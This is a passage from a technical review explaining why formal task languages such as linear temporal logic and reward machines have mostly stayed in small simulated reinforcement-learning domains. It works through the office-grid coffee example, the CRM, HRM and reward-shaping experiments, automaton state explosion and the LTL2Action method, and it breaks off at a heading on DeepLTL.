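# Why formal task languages stayed confined to small reinforcement-learning domains

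## What formal task languages are and where they are used

A formal task language has exact syntax and meaning and is used to state tasks that unfold over time. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from reward, researchers use these languages to specify what a learning agent should do, in what order, and what it should avoid. The two dominant kinds are temporal logics, which express a task as a formula, and reward machines, which express it as a small diagram of stages. Both give a task a single meaning, and a computer can check step by step whether the agent is carrying it out.

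Researchers have combined these languages with reinforcement learning for about a decade. Most of that work uses gridworlds (simulated floors divided into squares) and other simulators that report the relevant events to the agent. Few people use the languages elsewhere, although they address the general problem of how to say precisely what an agent should do.

### Reward that depends on the past

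*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard reinforcement-learning loop. At each time step, the agent observes the state s of its environment and chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a numerical reward r(s, a, s′). The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected return. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call this model a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the reward and the odds of what comes next depend only on the latest step.

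A person has to write the reward function, because agents don't perceive reward in the world. This is easy when the reward depends only on the latest step. It is harder when the reward also depends on earlier steps, as with the instruction "bring coffee to the office without breaking a decoration". This instruction comes from the office gridworld that Toro Icarte and colleagues use as their running example. The agent moves in four directions. It picks up coffee by stepping on the coffee square, delivers it by stepping on the office square, and breaks a decoration by stepping on one.

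Suppose the state is only the agent's position. When the agent enters the office, whether it earns a reward depends on whether it has already visited the coffee square, which its position does not show. A reward that depends on earlier history and not only on the latest step is called non-Markovian. Ordinary learning algorithms cannot handle such rewards. Q-learning, for example, keeps one value estimate for each pair of state and action, so it has a single set of estimates for each square in the corridor between the coffee and the office, even though the right direction there differs before and after the pickup.

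A programmer can fix this one case by adding a "has coffee" flag to the state. Formal task languages automate this kind of bookkeeping for a large class of tasks.

Formal task languages track propositions, which are named events or conditions that are true or false at each step, such as "coffee" or "decoration". The full set of propositions for an environment is its event vocabulary, and a labelling function determines which of them are true at each step. *LTL and Beyond*, by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, writes this function as L: S × A × S → 2^P. It takes a state, an action and the resulting state, and returns a subset of the vocabulary P. The office grid has eight propositions (coffee, mail, office, decoration and four marked locations), and labelling a step means looking up which square the agent stands on.

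Outside a grid, the lookup takes engineering work. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must reach a box and confirm that it is item H123 and weighs less than 10 units. A programmer usually writes one piece of code to compare distances and another to query the inventory database, and little of this code can be reused for the next task. The formula or machine that uses the resulting labels does not check whether they are correct.

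### The coffee task as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators over a sequence of steps to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). Two of them are basic:

- X φ ("next") holds at a step if φ holds at the following step.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at step t if ψ holds at some step j, with j ≥ t, and φ holds at every step from t up to but not including j.

Two more are abbreviations. F φ ("eventually") stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always") stands for ¬F¬φ. LTL proper concerns infinite sequences. Its variant LTLf has the same syntax and applies to finite ones, which suits a delivery that ends. In LTLf the coffee task becomes:

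F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration

The agent is at the coffee at some step, is in the office at that step or a later one, and never stands on a decoration. Camacho and colleagues translate instructions for a Minecraft-like world the same way. "Always avoid zombies" becomes G ¬near_zombie. "If it's night time, stay in the shed until daylight" becomes G(is_night → at_shelter). The formula omits "until" because requiring the agent to be at the shelter on every night step already covers it.

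Whoever writes the formula must decide things that the English sentence leaves open, such as whether the agent may break a decoration after delivering the coffee. The formula above forbids that for as long as the run continues. Someone who cares only about the journey would write ¬decoration U (coffee ∧ (¬decoration U (office ∧ ¬decoration))). If the run stops at delivery, the two versions agree.

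To check a run against a formula, software translates the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads a sequence of events and tracks whether the formula is satisfied, violated or still undecided. The first coffee formula needs four states: no coffee yet, coffee fetched, coffee delivered and decoration broken. The label of each step either moves the automaton to another state or leaves it where it is. A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton ends in "coffee delivered". Once the automaton enters "decoration broken", it can't leave that state.

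Tasks that never end need a different test of success. "Keep returning to the office forever" is written G F office, and no finite run can show whether it has been satisfied. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) uses a type of automaton that accepts an infinite run if the run passes through accepting states infinitely often.

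### The coffee task as a machine

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads propositions and outputs the agent's reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues define it by a finite set U of machine states, a starting state u₀, a set of terminal states, a rule that picks the next machine state based on the current state and which propositions are true, and a rule that supplies the reward. The general form outputs a reward function for the current stage, while the simple form outputs a number. The coffee task needs only a simple machine with two non-terminal states.

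| Machine state | What is true at this step | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | neither coffee nor decoration | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | neither office nor decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ | office and no decoration | end | 1 |

An agent that walks straight into the office receives no reward, because the machine is still in u₀. If it passes the coffee square first, the machine moves to u₁, and reaching the office then gives a reward of 1.

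Camacho and colleagues propose reward machines as a common format into which software can translate LTLf, regular expressions and several other languages. The software first turns the formula into an automaton and then attaches rewards to it, which is why a reward machine resembles the four-state automaton. Users can therefore write in whichever notation is most convenient, and the learning algorithm only has to handle reward machines.

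Toro Icarte and colleagues state exactly which rewards the format can express. A machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. A larger machine can express a non-Markovian reward if the reward depends on history only through finitely many patterns that regular expressions can describe. A few more states let a machine reward the third coffee, but no machine can give a reward equal to the number of coffees so far, because counting without limit would require a new state for every coffee.

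The agent learns over the product state space, the set of all pairs ⟨s, u⟩ of an environment state and a machine state. On a grid of 100 squares, the two working states of the coffee machine make 200 pairs. Each corridor square now has two entries, one for the way to the coffee and one for the way back, and the reward is Markovian again over these pairs. Q-learning works without modification, and any policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original problem. The drawback is that the state space grows with the number of stages, so a ten-stage task on the same grid has 1,000 pairs. However, the agent can now see the stages of its task, and Toro Icarte and colleagues designed methods that use them to learn from fewer steps.

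### Where the languages came from

LTL is much older than its use in learning. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about programs, and according to Olivieri and colleagues it is now the most common language for specifying system properties in formal verification, the field concerned with proving hardware and software correct. Temporal logic has been used to write rewards since at least 1996, when Bacchus and colleagues applied a temporal logic that refers to past states to decision processes. De Giacomo and Vardi introduced the present form of LTLf in 2013.

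Researchers linked formal task languages to reinforcement learning in the 2010s. According to Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, the early attempts, from 2014 on, needed a model of how the environment responds to actions, which a learning agent usually lacks. Later methods, including the reward machines that Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, do not need such a model.

Another line of work uses signal temporal logic (STL). Its predicates are inequalities over measured quantities, such as "position above 3", and its operators can carry time limits. A robustness score measures the margin by which a run satisfies or violates a formula. The score depends on the whole run, so the reward is again non-Markovian, and two recent papers address this with reward machines. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) builds the machine from the formula. *On Tackling Complex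 Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses a handwritten machine and detects its events with short STL formulas.

### What researchers test them on now

The papers by Olivieri and colleagues and by Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, along with two further works, show what current test environments are like. One is Shao's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2025), which has a chapter on LTL. The other is *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which Zhang, Zhou and Kan train a neural network to turn LTL formulas into guidance for an agent.

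| Work | Year | Language | Test environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao | 2025 | LTL | Probabilistic Gate, Frozen Lake, Office World |
| Bozkurt and colleagues | 2025 | LTL | simulated continuous control with physical contact |
| Olivieri and colleagues | 2026 | LTLf with arithmetic predicates | continuous control |
| Gómez Ruiz and colleagues | 2026 | reward machines with STL | Minigrid, cart-pole, simulated highway driving |
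| Bozkurt and colleagues | 2026 | STL turned into reward machines | CartPole, Reacher, Pusher, Fetch, Adroit (all simulated) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | LTL that a finite run can satisfy | LetterWorld, ZoneEnv, Robosuite, DexArt (simulated); a Franka Panda robot arm |

The six works are a small, non-random sample, but they show that formal task languages are now used with simulated robot arms and hands as well as gridworlds. Some of these robots are hard to control, so the common description "small domain" fits the physics poorly.

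The tasks use a small vocabulary of events, even when the agent's body is complex. In the 2026 experiments of Bozkurt and colleagues, the bodies range from a cart with a pole on it to a many-jointed robotic hand, yet every task concerns one number x, the horizontal position of the cart, fingertip, gripper or hand. The agent must bring x above 3 and later below −3, while keeping it between −6 and 6 throughout. A harder version also requires the agent to return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit to a target. The whole vocabulary consists of six inequalities over x. On the version without the time limit, the agents learned to satisfy the formula in essentially every test run. Zhang and colleagues use richer scenes but similarly short lists of events. Their toilet task consists of approaching the lid, grasping it and opening it.

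Zhang and colleagues also give the clearest example of these languages being used outside simulators. They ran two tasks on a physical Franka Emika Panda arm, stacking and a clean-up in which the robot pushes one object and then picks up and places another. The evidence is thin, however. They report success rates from 34% (dispensers) to 79% (taps) for simulated objects that the agent had not met in training, but for the physical arm they provide only snapshots and a video, with no success rate. The arm also relied on a camera reading AprilTags, printed square markers that gave the system the object positions a simulator would otherwise provide. Recognising events in an untidy room without such tags is a different problem.

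The logics themselves have plenty of practical uses in industry. The 2026 paper by Bozkurt and colleagues lists robotics, traffic and medical systems among the successful applications of STL. But engineers can use a temporal formula to check a finished system, or to compute a controller from a known model, without any agent learning from it. None of the six works describes a commercial system that learned its behaviour from a formula or a reward machine. Such systems may exist, since companies do not publish everything and six academic works could easily miss them. The sample supports only the narrower claim that, in published reinforcement-learning research, formal task languages are still used mostly in simulation, with few events and with detectors that the experimenters supply.

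### Five candidate explanations

Several causes could produce this pattern, and more than one may be at work.

A computer scientist would probably first blame the size of the automaton, which may grow so fast with the length of the formula that realistic tasks become unmanageable. Researchers call this state explosion. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues observe that translation from temporal logic typically produces large automata, and they give this as a reason to write the automaton by hand. The explanation is stronger if tasks that people actually want have enormous automata, and weaker if most useful tasks resemble the coffee errand or if agents can follow long formulas without anyone building the full automaton.

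A second possibility is that some temporal goals are impossible to learn with guarantees, however long the agent trains. A proof of this would matter little unless it covered goals of practical interest that users couldn't replace with slightly weaker ones outside its scope. Even then, the lack of a guarantee may not prevent wide use. Deep Q-networks, the neural-network form of Q-learning, also lack a guarantee of convergence, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note, yet they came into wide use.

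The problem may instead be the event vocabulary. For each new environment, someone must choose the propositions and build a reliable detector for every one, which may take more work than the formula saves. Olivieri and colleagues complain that most work treats the labelling function as a black box, which invites errors and makes it harder to reuse a specification for another task. If this is the main obstacle, formal languages should do well where the environment already supplies the events and badly where detectors make mistakes. If accurate detectors became easy to build and formal languages still gained no new users, that would be evidence against this explanation.

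Another explanation is that much of the effort in reinforcement learning has moved to language models, whose training may have no place for a formula over steps. Language models are trained with preference feedback, which is judgements of which of two outputs is better, and with verifiable rewards, which come from programs that check an output. This explanation depends on whether the order of events matters to those training signals. It would be undermined if a language model learned markedly better from a temporal formula, and weakened to a lesser degree if deep learning adopted some other formal language.

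Finally, the cause may be social. People who know temporal logic and people who train large models may work in separate communities with different tools, conferences and problems. Signs of this would be that use did not rise after researchers removed technical obstacles, or that the same ideas reappeared under new names. If large laboratories had tried the languages and dropped them for technical reasons, this separation would explain very little.

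These five do not include sparse reward, although several of the papers above treat it as a central difficulty. An agent that earns 1 for a completed delivery and 0 for everything else may explore for a long time before it learns anything. But any all-or-nothing reward has this problem, whatever notation it is written in, so sparse reward cannot by itself explain why formal task languages in particular have stayed confined to small domains.

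## The first reward-machine experiments: office grid, crafting, water world and HalfCheetah

Most learning agents receive a number from the reward function after each step and have to find out by trial and error what it depends on. With a reward machine, the programmer gives the agent a diagram of the whole task. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced the idea in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), with one learning algorithm and three test environments. Their longer journal paper, *Reward Machines* (2022), added two algorithms, a simulated robot and measurements of computing time. The gains in both papers are large, so this section covers how the methods work and how much the environments helped them.

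### Learning with the diagram in view

The simplest method is ordinary Q-learning over the product state space, with an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return for each pair ⟨s, u⟩ and action a. After each step the agent moves the estimate part of the way towards

r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′),

where u′ is the new machine state and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. If the step ends the task, the target is just r. This method is the baseline in the 2022 experiments. It uses the machine as a memory and a source of reward, and ignores everything else in the diagram.

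Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) get more out of it. Suppose an agent without coffee walks into the office. The baseline learns one fact, that this step earns nothing in state u₀ (no coffee yet). But the diagram also shows what the same step would have earned in u₁ (has coffee): the task would have ended with a reward of 1. CRM adds this second record to the agent's experience. After every real step from s to s′ it goes through all the machine states ū and produces, for each one, the record

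⟨s, ū, a, reward from ū, s′, next machine state from ū⟩.

An agent that wanders without coffee therefore learns the way to the office, and when it finds the coffee it already knows the rest of the route. CRM adds two lines to the Q-learning algorithm. On a grid it still converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, because CRM varies only the agent's position in the task, and the probability of moving from s to s′ is the same in every machine state.

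The 2018 algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), uses the same idea but keeps separate estimates for each machine state. On a grid, QRM and CRM make identical updates. With neural networks, CRM is much easier to program because it needs only one network, while QRM needs one for each machine state.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) trains a small policy, called an option, for each arrow in the machine's diagram. Each option learns to make the machine follow its arrow, and a higher-level policy chooses which option to run next. For the task of bringing both coffee and mail to the office, in either order, the machine has nine arrows, including four that lead from a state back to itself. One option fetches the coffee first, another fetches the mail first, and the higher-level policy can learn to pick whichever is closer.

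HRM learns quickly because every step trains all the options at once. But it can settle on an inferior policy however long it trains, because each option ignores what comes after it. For example, the option for fetching coffee heads for the nearest coffee, even if a more distant one lies on a shorter route to the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues also helped HRM by removing the options for staying in the same machine state and those that led to bad endings such as a broken decoration.

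### Reward shaping, worked through

The remaining method deals with sparse reward by giving the agent extra reward along the way. It first computes a value v(u) for each machine state as if the agent could follow any arrow it chose at every step. In the coffee task with a discount factor of 0.9, one arrow leads from u₁ to a reward of 1, so v(u₁) = 1. The state u₀ is one step further from the reward, so v(u₀) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Terminal states have the value 0. The method then sets a potential Φ(u) = −v(u) and adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward of each step.

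| What the agent does | Machine states | Shaping reward | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| moves about without coffee | u₀ → u₀ | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 | 0 |
| picks up the coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| moves about with coffee | u₁ → u₁ | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 | 0 |
| breaks a decoration before the coffee | u₀ → end | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0 |
| breaks a decoration after the coffee | u₁ → end | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |
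| delivers the coffee | u₁ → end | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |

Some of these rewards look perverse. The agent gets 0.09 per step for waiting before it has the coffee and 0.1 afterward, which is the intended incentive to fetch the coffee, but it gets 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out this side effect. They could not give bad endings a lower potential because the method relies on a theorem, proved by Ng and colleagues in 1999, that requires every terminal state to have the same potential.

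Shaping nevertheless leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because the shaping rewards add up to the same discounted total on every run. Each step adds γΦ(u′), and the next step subtracts Φ(u′), which discounting reduces to the same amount. Everything cancels except −Φ(u₀), which is 0.9. An agent that breaks a decoration on its first step collects 0.9 immediately. One that waits forever collects 0.09 + 0.081 + 0.0729 + …, which also comes to 0.9. An agent that picks up the coffee on its third step and delivers it on its sixth collects 0.09 + 0.081 + 0 + 0.0729 + 0.0656 + 0.5905, which is again 0.9. But the delivery also earns the task reward, worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 at the start of the run, so this agent's total is 1.49, while the other two get 0.9. Shaping does change when the rewards arrive, which can make learning faster or slower.

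### The office and crafting grids

The agent had four tasks in the office grid: deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol locations A, B, C and D, all without breaking a decoration. It practised them in rotation, one task per episode. Toro Icarte and colleagues ran 60 independent trials and measured the average reward per step, scaled so that an optimal policy scores 1. CRM quickly learned to solve all four tasks optimally and far outperformed the baseline. HRM learned faster than CRM at first but levelled off below the optimum. Shaping helped the baseline and CRM but hurt HRM, and the researchers say they are not certain why.

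They then ran 60 new trials on only the hardest task, delivering both coffee and mail. CRM still performed best, but by a smaller margin. CRM gains more when the agent rotates among several tasks, because each step then also produces records for the tasks it isn't working on. The 2018 paper had only multitask experiments, and they later wrote that this had created the misconception that QRM worked only in that setting.

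The two papers also measure performance differently, which affects how bad the hierarchical methods look. The 2018 paper used discounted reward as a share of the best achievable, which falls exponentially with the number of extra steps. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a policy that takes 104 steps where the best one takes 100. It scores 0.66 on the older measure with a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.41 with 0.8, but 0.96 in both cases on the newer one, average reward per step. Some of the "suboptimal" policies in the 2018 graphs may therefore have taken only a few more steps than necessary.

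The crafting grid resembles the game Minecraft. The agent gathers wood, grass and iron and turns them into objects at a workbench, a toolshed or a factory. The ten tasks come from earlier work by Andreas and colleagues, who wrote each one as a fixed sequence of sub-goals. The shortest sequences have two sub-goals, such as getting wood and then using the toolshed to make a plank. The longest, for getting a gem, has five: get wood, use the workbench, get iron, use the toolshed and use the axe. Reward machines let the researchers drop needless ordering, so an agent building a bridge may collect the iron and the wood in either order before going to the factory.

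On ten random maps with six trials each, the methods ranked much as they had in the office, but the gap was far wider. Reward was so rare in this larger world that the researchers call plain Q-learning "hopeless". QRM had already outperformed Q-learning and two hierarchical baselines in the 2018 experiments, which used three trials per map. The advantage of reward machines grew as the tasks got harder, which counts against the idea that they help only on trivial problems.

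### Water world

In water world, coloured balls drift around a two-dimensional box and bounce off its walls. The agent, a white ball, can speed up in any of four directions. Because positions and velocities are real numbers, a table of estimates no longer works, and the agent uses a neural network instead (Double DQN, a refinement of deep Q-networks). An event occurs when the agent touches a red, green, blue, cyan, yellow or magenta ball. Some of the ten tasks only require touching red and then green. Others require two sequences of three colours, which the agent may interleave, or a strict sequence in which touching any other colour means failure.

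Toro Icarte and colleagues used ten random maps with two trials each. CRM did best when one network learned all ten tasks, and it also found better policies than the other methods on the strict red, green and blue task alone. HRM again learned faster at first but ended with lower performance. Shaping, which had helped on the grids, made every method worse in the multitask runs.

Part of CRM's lead in water world could come from training on more data per step. At each step the baseline network trained on 32 stored records, while the CRM network trained on 32 for every state of the reward machine. CRM needs larger batches to take in its extra records, but larger batches alone may make a network improve faster.

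### HalfCheetah

HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot that moves forwards and backwards along a line. It has six joints, and at every step the agent chooses how much force to apply to each. Toro Icarte and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for continuous actions, as the underlying learner here, and ran each of two tasks 20 times.

In the first, the robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between points A and B. It earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap and paid a small penalty for using large forces. By the end of training, CRM completed 9 laps per episode on average and HRM about 6. HRM lost time at the turns because each option was trained only to reach its point, so the robot arrived at full speed and overshot, while CRM learned to brake beforehand.

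The DDPG baseline was still no better than a random policy after 30 million steps, which took more than three days. Because so much more training didn't help the baseline, larger batches are an unlikely explanation for CRM's success on this task. CRM could learn because a robot that reaches A by accident when it should be heading for B still generates useful experience for the stage in which A is the goal.

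The researchers designed the second task to be hard for CRM. The robot had to pass B, C, D and E and reach F, and only F gave the reward of 1,000. Until the robot reaches F, no step would have earned that reward in any machine state, so relabelling old steps produces no successful examples to learn from. HRM gives a bonus at every point along the way, and running at full speed from each point to the next is close to the best policy. HRM reached F in fewer than 90 steps. CRM took 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable.

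In *Exploiting Reward Machines with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Domains*, Sun and Lespérance later repeated the lap task ten times with CRM and HRM and got results consistent with the original ones. They then combined CRM with other learners. With soft actor-critic, a method that rewards the agent for keeping its behaviour varied, CRM reached the DDPG version's performance up to 20 times faster and completed about 11 laps in its best episodes, three more than with DDPG.

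CRM failed to complete the tasks with TD3, a method designed to keep its value estimates low, although TD3 without the counterfactual records could handle the easier ones. Sun and Lespérance suspect that TD3 undervalues the actions that advance the machine. CRM also did very poorly with PPO, an on-policy method, which learns from the behaviour of its current policy. It is unclear how such a method could make good use of counterfactual records. In their tests, HRM did reasonably well on HalfCheetah but poorly with Ant, a four-legged robot that moves in any direction on a plane. With Ant, locally good moves are more often bad for the task as a whole.

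### What the gains cost in computing time

The graphs in both papers count environment steps, and by that measure CRM and HRM are efficient. The comparison is different for computing time. These are the average running times in the 2022 experiments without shaping; adding shaping changed them little.

| Environment | Training | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid (seconds) | one task | 2.5 | 11.9 | 16.1 |
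| | four tasks | 2.9 | 32.1 | 38.6 |
| Crafting grid (minutes) | one task | 0.9 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| | ten tasks | 1.3 | 49.2 | 62.4 |
| Water world (hours) | one task | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| | ten tasks | 3.1 | 23.4 | 37.1 |
| HalfCheetah (hours) | first task | 7.7 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| | second task | 7.1 | 7.4 | 5.7 |

At each step on a grid, the baseline makes one update, CRM makes one for each machine state and HRM makes one for each arrow in the machine. When training rotates through several tasks, CRM and HRM make these updates for every task's machine, which is why CRM took about 38 times as long as the baseline on the ten crafting tasks. The grid runs used a single processor core. Water world and HalfCheetah ran on a graphics processor, which handles large batches in parallel, and there a single task took little or no extra time.

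Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the resources each step uses. A gridworld step takes very little computation, so a slow learner can often make up the difference by training longer. Saving steps would matter most on a physical robot, where every step takes time and wears out parts. In the lap task, however, CRM was valuable even in a simulator, because the baseline never found the reward.

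### What the environments supplied for free

All four environments reported events exactly. In the researchers' published code, the file that attaches reward machines to an environment, *rm_environment.py*, requires each environment to supply its own labelling function, called get_events(). In HalfCheetah this function only has to check the robot's position, which the simulator already tracks. The vocabularies were small, with eight events in the office, eight in the list of crafting tasks, six colours in water world and six marked points for the robot. No task that could be completed needed more than six events. Episodes also took little enough computation to be repeated thousands of times.

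The methods depended most directly on detecting events without error. Toro Icarte and colleagues concede that perfect detectors are unrealistic in many real problems, and that if a detector sometimes fails, it is unclear which state the machine should move to next. No detector in their experiments made a mistake, so the results cannot show how fast the gains would shrink as errors increased. CRM is probably more vulnerable to such errors than the baseline, because it copies a wrong label into the records for every machine state. But the baseline uses the same labels, so error-free detection does not explain why CRM beat it.

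The small vocabularies mattered more to the people who set up the experiments than to the learning algorithms, whose workload depends on the number of states and transitions in the machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues argued in 2018 that once someone has defined the events of an environment, writing another task for it is straightforward, and the ten crafting tasks built from eight events support this. But somebody must write a new get_events() for each new environment.

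The advantage does not seem to have come from the tasks being short, since it was greater in the crafting grid than in the office. Alechina and Logan take a similar view in *Lecture 2* of a university course on the subject. They say that standard learning over the product state space is often enough for fairly simple tasks, while CRM can save many steps on complex tasks with many sub-tasks. CRM needs sub-goals to overlap, so that an agent pursuing one stumbles on others. It struggled on the run to F, which had little overlap. It would have the same trouble with a long task whose only reward comes at the end, after stages that the agent rarely reaches by accident.

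Even the efficient methods needed episodes that ran quickly. The crafting and water-world graphs extend to 1.5 million training steps. A physical robot taking one step per second would need more than 17 days of nonstop operation to complete one run of that length, and the crafting experiment had 60 runs for each method. A new task may also require training from scratch, because Toro Icarte and colleagues did not know how to train a policy that would transfer to unseen reward machines. Retraining in a simulator takes an hour or a day.

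The short tasks helped limit CRM's computation. CRM makes a record for every machine state after every step, so a machine with two or six states needs only a few records per step, while one with a million states would need a million. Toro Icarte and colleagues foresaw this problem in 2018 and suggested updating only a random subset of the sub-policies when there are too many. This would limit the computation per step but lose some of the shared learning that made the method fast.

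## How large the automata grow, and agents that avoid building them

Many researchers regard state explosion as the main obstacle to larger tasks, and it would also increase the computation CRM needs. In *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026) note that generating an automaton from a formula takes a lot of computation, and find it unsurprising that practical examples rarely go beyond simple tasks such as reaching one place while avoiding another.

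### Where the two exponentials come from

In the worst case, the size of the automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi) gives the same worst case for the time needed to compile an LTLf task and learn from it. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) cites the same bound for LTL and limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which read infinite runs and are deterministic except for certain jumps that the agent chooses.

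The standard translation from formula to automaton has two steps, and each can increase the size exponentially. Software first builds a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same label. Each state is a set of subformulas that the rest of the run must satisfy, so a formula with m subformulas can produce up to 2^m states.

The software then makes the automaton deterministic, because a learning agent must track its current stage without guessing what will happen later. Each new state stands for the set of old states that the run so far could have reached. N old states give up to 2^N such sets, and N can be 2^m, so the total can reach 2^(2^m). This step is more complicated for infinite runs, but the bound is still doubly exponential.

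Suppose a formula requires the agent to be at the coffee on the tenth step from the end. A nondeterministic automaton needs only 11 states, because it can guess which coffee visit is the right one and count the remaining steps. A deterministic automaton must track whether the agent was at the coffee on each of the last ten steps, which takes 2^10 = 1,024 states.

Both exponentials appear together in a formula that checks whether the ten-digit binary code at the end of a run also occurred earlier. The formula takes a few hundred symbols. The deterministic automaton must record which of the 1,024 possible codes have occurred, and there are 2^1,024 possible sets of them, a number with 309 digits. A robot is unlikely to be given this task, but it shows why no translation can be efficient for every formula.

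### Ten errands in order, and in any order

Everyday tasks can also produce large automata. If an agent must bring about n events in a fixed order, the formula is F(p₁ ∧ F(p₂ ∧ … F pₙ)). The automaton tracks only how many events have happened, so it needs n + 1 states. If the order doesn't matter, the formula F p₁ ∧ F p₂ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ is about as long, but the automaton has to track which events have happened, and that takes 2^n states.

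The table gives the number of automaton states and the size of the product state space on a grid of 165 cells.

| Events | States, fixed order | States, any order | Product, fixed order | Product, any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 660 | 1,320 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 1,815 | 168,960 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 3,465 | 173,015,040 |

With 20 unordered errands, Q-learning with a table would have to visit most of 173 million pairs, many of them repeatedly.

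However, the agent's memory of its progress is only 20 yes-or-no flags. Twenty machines with two states each could track them, and a neural network could take them as 20 extra inputs. The explosion is therefore a serious problem for methods that treat every combination separately, but much less of one for methods that can generalise across combinations.

The size of an automaton's input alphabet does not depend on its number of states. A vocabulary P allows 2^|P| possible labels, which is 256 for the eight propositions of the office grid and over a million for 20 propositions. Often only a few of these labels can occur. If no office square has more than one event, the agent can meet only nine labels, one for each event and one for an empty square. The alphabet becomes a problem when many events can occur together in any combination.

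### LTL2Action: rewriting the formula after each step

Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, avoid the translation altogether. After every step, their software rewrites the formula into whatever remains to be done, a procedure called progression that Bacchus and Kabanza proposed in 2000. A proposition becomes "true" or "false" according to the step's label. "Next φ" becomes φ. The rule for "until" is

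prog(φ U ψ) = prog(ψ) ∨ (prog(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

In words, either ψ starts to hold now, or φ holds now and the whole "until" formula still applies. The rewriting goes as follows for the task of fetching coffee and delivering it without breaking a decoration on the way.

| Label of the step | Formula that remains | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | ¬decoration U (coffee ∧ (¬decoration U office)) | 0 |
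| coffee | ¬decoration U office | 0 |
| office | true | 1 |

Breaking a decoration before delivery turns the formula into "false", which ends the episode with a reward of −1. At the coffee step, the rule gives "(¬decoration U office) or the original formula". The second half is redundant, since any run that satisfies it also satisfies the first. Vaezipoor and colleagues use a program called Spot to remove such redundancies after each step.

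The agent receives its observation together with the remaining formula, and the reward is Markovian over these pairs. The remaining formula serves as the automaton state, so this approach does not reduce the number of possible states. Ten unordered errands still have 1,024 possible remaining formulas, but a single run passes through at most 11 of them, and the software constructs only those.

In exchange, the neural network has to choose sensible actions for formulas it was not trained on. LTL2Action uses a graph neural network, which takes the formula as a tree of operators and propositions. Vaezipoor and colleagues also pretrained this network in an artificial environment with no space to move through, where each action makes one proposition true. The network could then learn what the operators mean before the agent learned to move.

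Their main test environment was LetterWorld, a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters that each appeared on two squares. A typical task was to visit C, A and B in that order and also D and A in that order, interleaving the two sequences freely. Training tasks had up to four sequences of up to five letters. The researchers then tested sequences of up to 15 letters, and separately up to 12 sequences at once. The formulas had up to 75 symbols in training and 210 in the tests, compared with at most 20 in the earlier work the researchers cite.

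The pretrained agent's average total reward was 0.98 on the longer sequences and 0.99 on the more numerous ones. These tasks contain nothing to avoid, so the averages equal the share of tasks completed. Twelve sequences of five letters allow up to 6^12 (about 2.2 billion) combinations of progress, although shared letters rule out many of them. The agent therefore completed tasks whose full automata could be far too large to explore state by state.

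These tasks were easier than their length suggests. A "myopic" agent, which was told only which letters would advance or ruin the formula, scored 0.94 and 0.99 on the same two tests. An agent that read the original formula without rewriting scored 0.03 and 0.54. The benefit seems to have come mostly from the rewriting, which determines what would help next, and less from the network's ability to interpret long formulas.

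Seeing the whole formula matters more when an early choice can rule out a later one. Vaezipoor and colleagues built a small world with two rooms, one containing a blue and a red square and the other a blue and a green square. The doors lock behind the agent. The task is to reach blue and then either red or green, depending on the episode. The myopic agent headed for a blue square without considering what came next and succeeded half the time, while LTL2Action learned to choose the right room.

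Tasks with letters to avoid were harder. When the number of parallel sequences rose from two to three, the pretrained agent's average reward fell from 0.97 to 0.64. LTL2Action also needs formulas that a finite run can show to be true or false. If the coffee task includes G ¬decoration, that part of the formula remains after the delivery and never becomes "true", so the agent never receives its reward.

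### DeepLTL: learning to follow paths through the automaton

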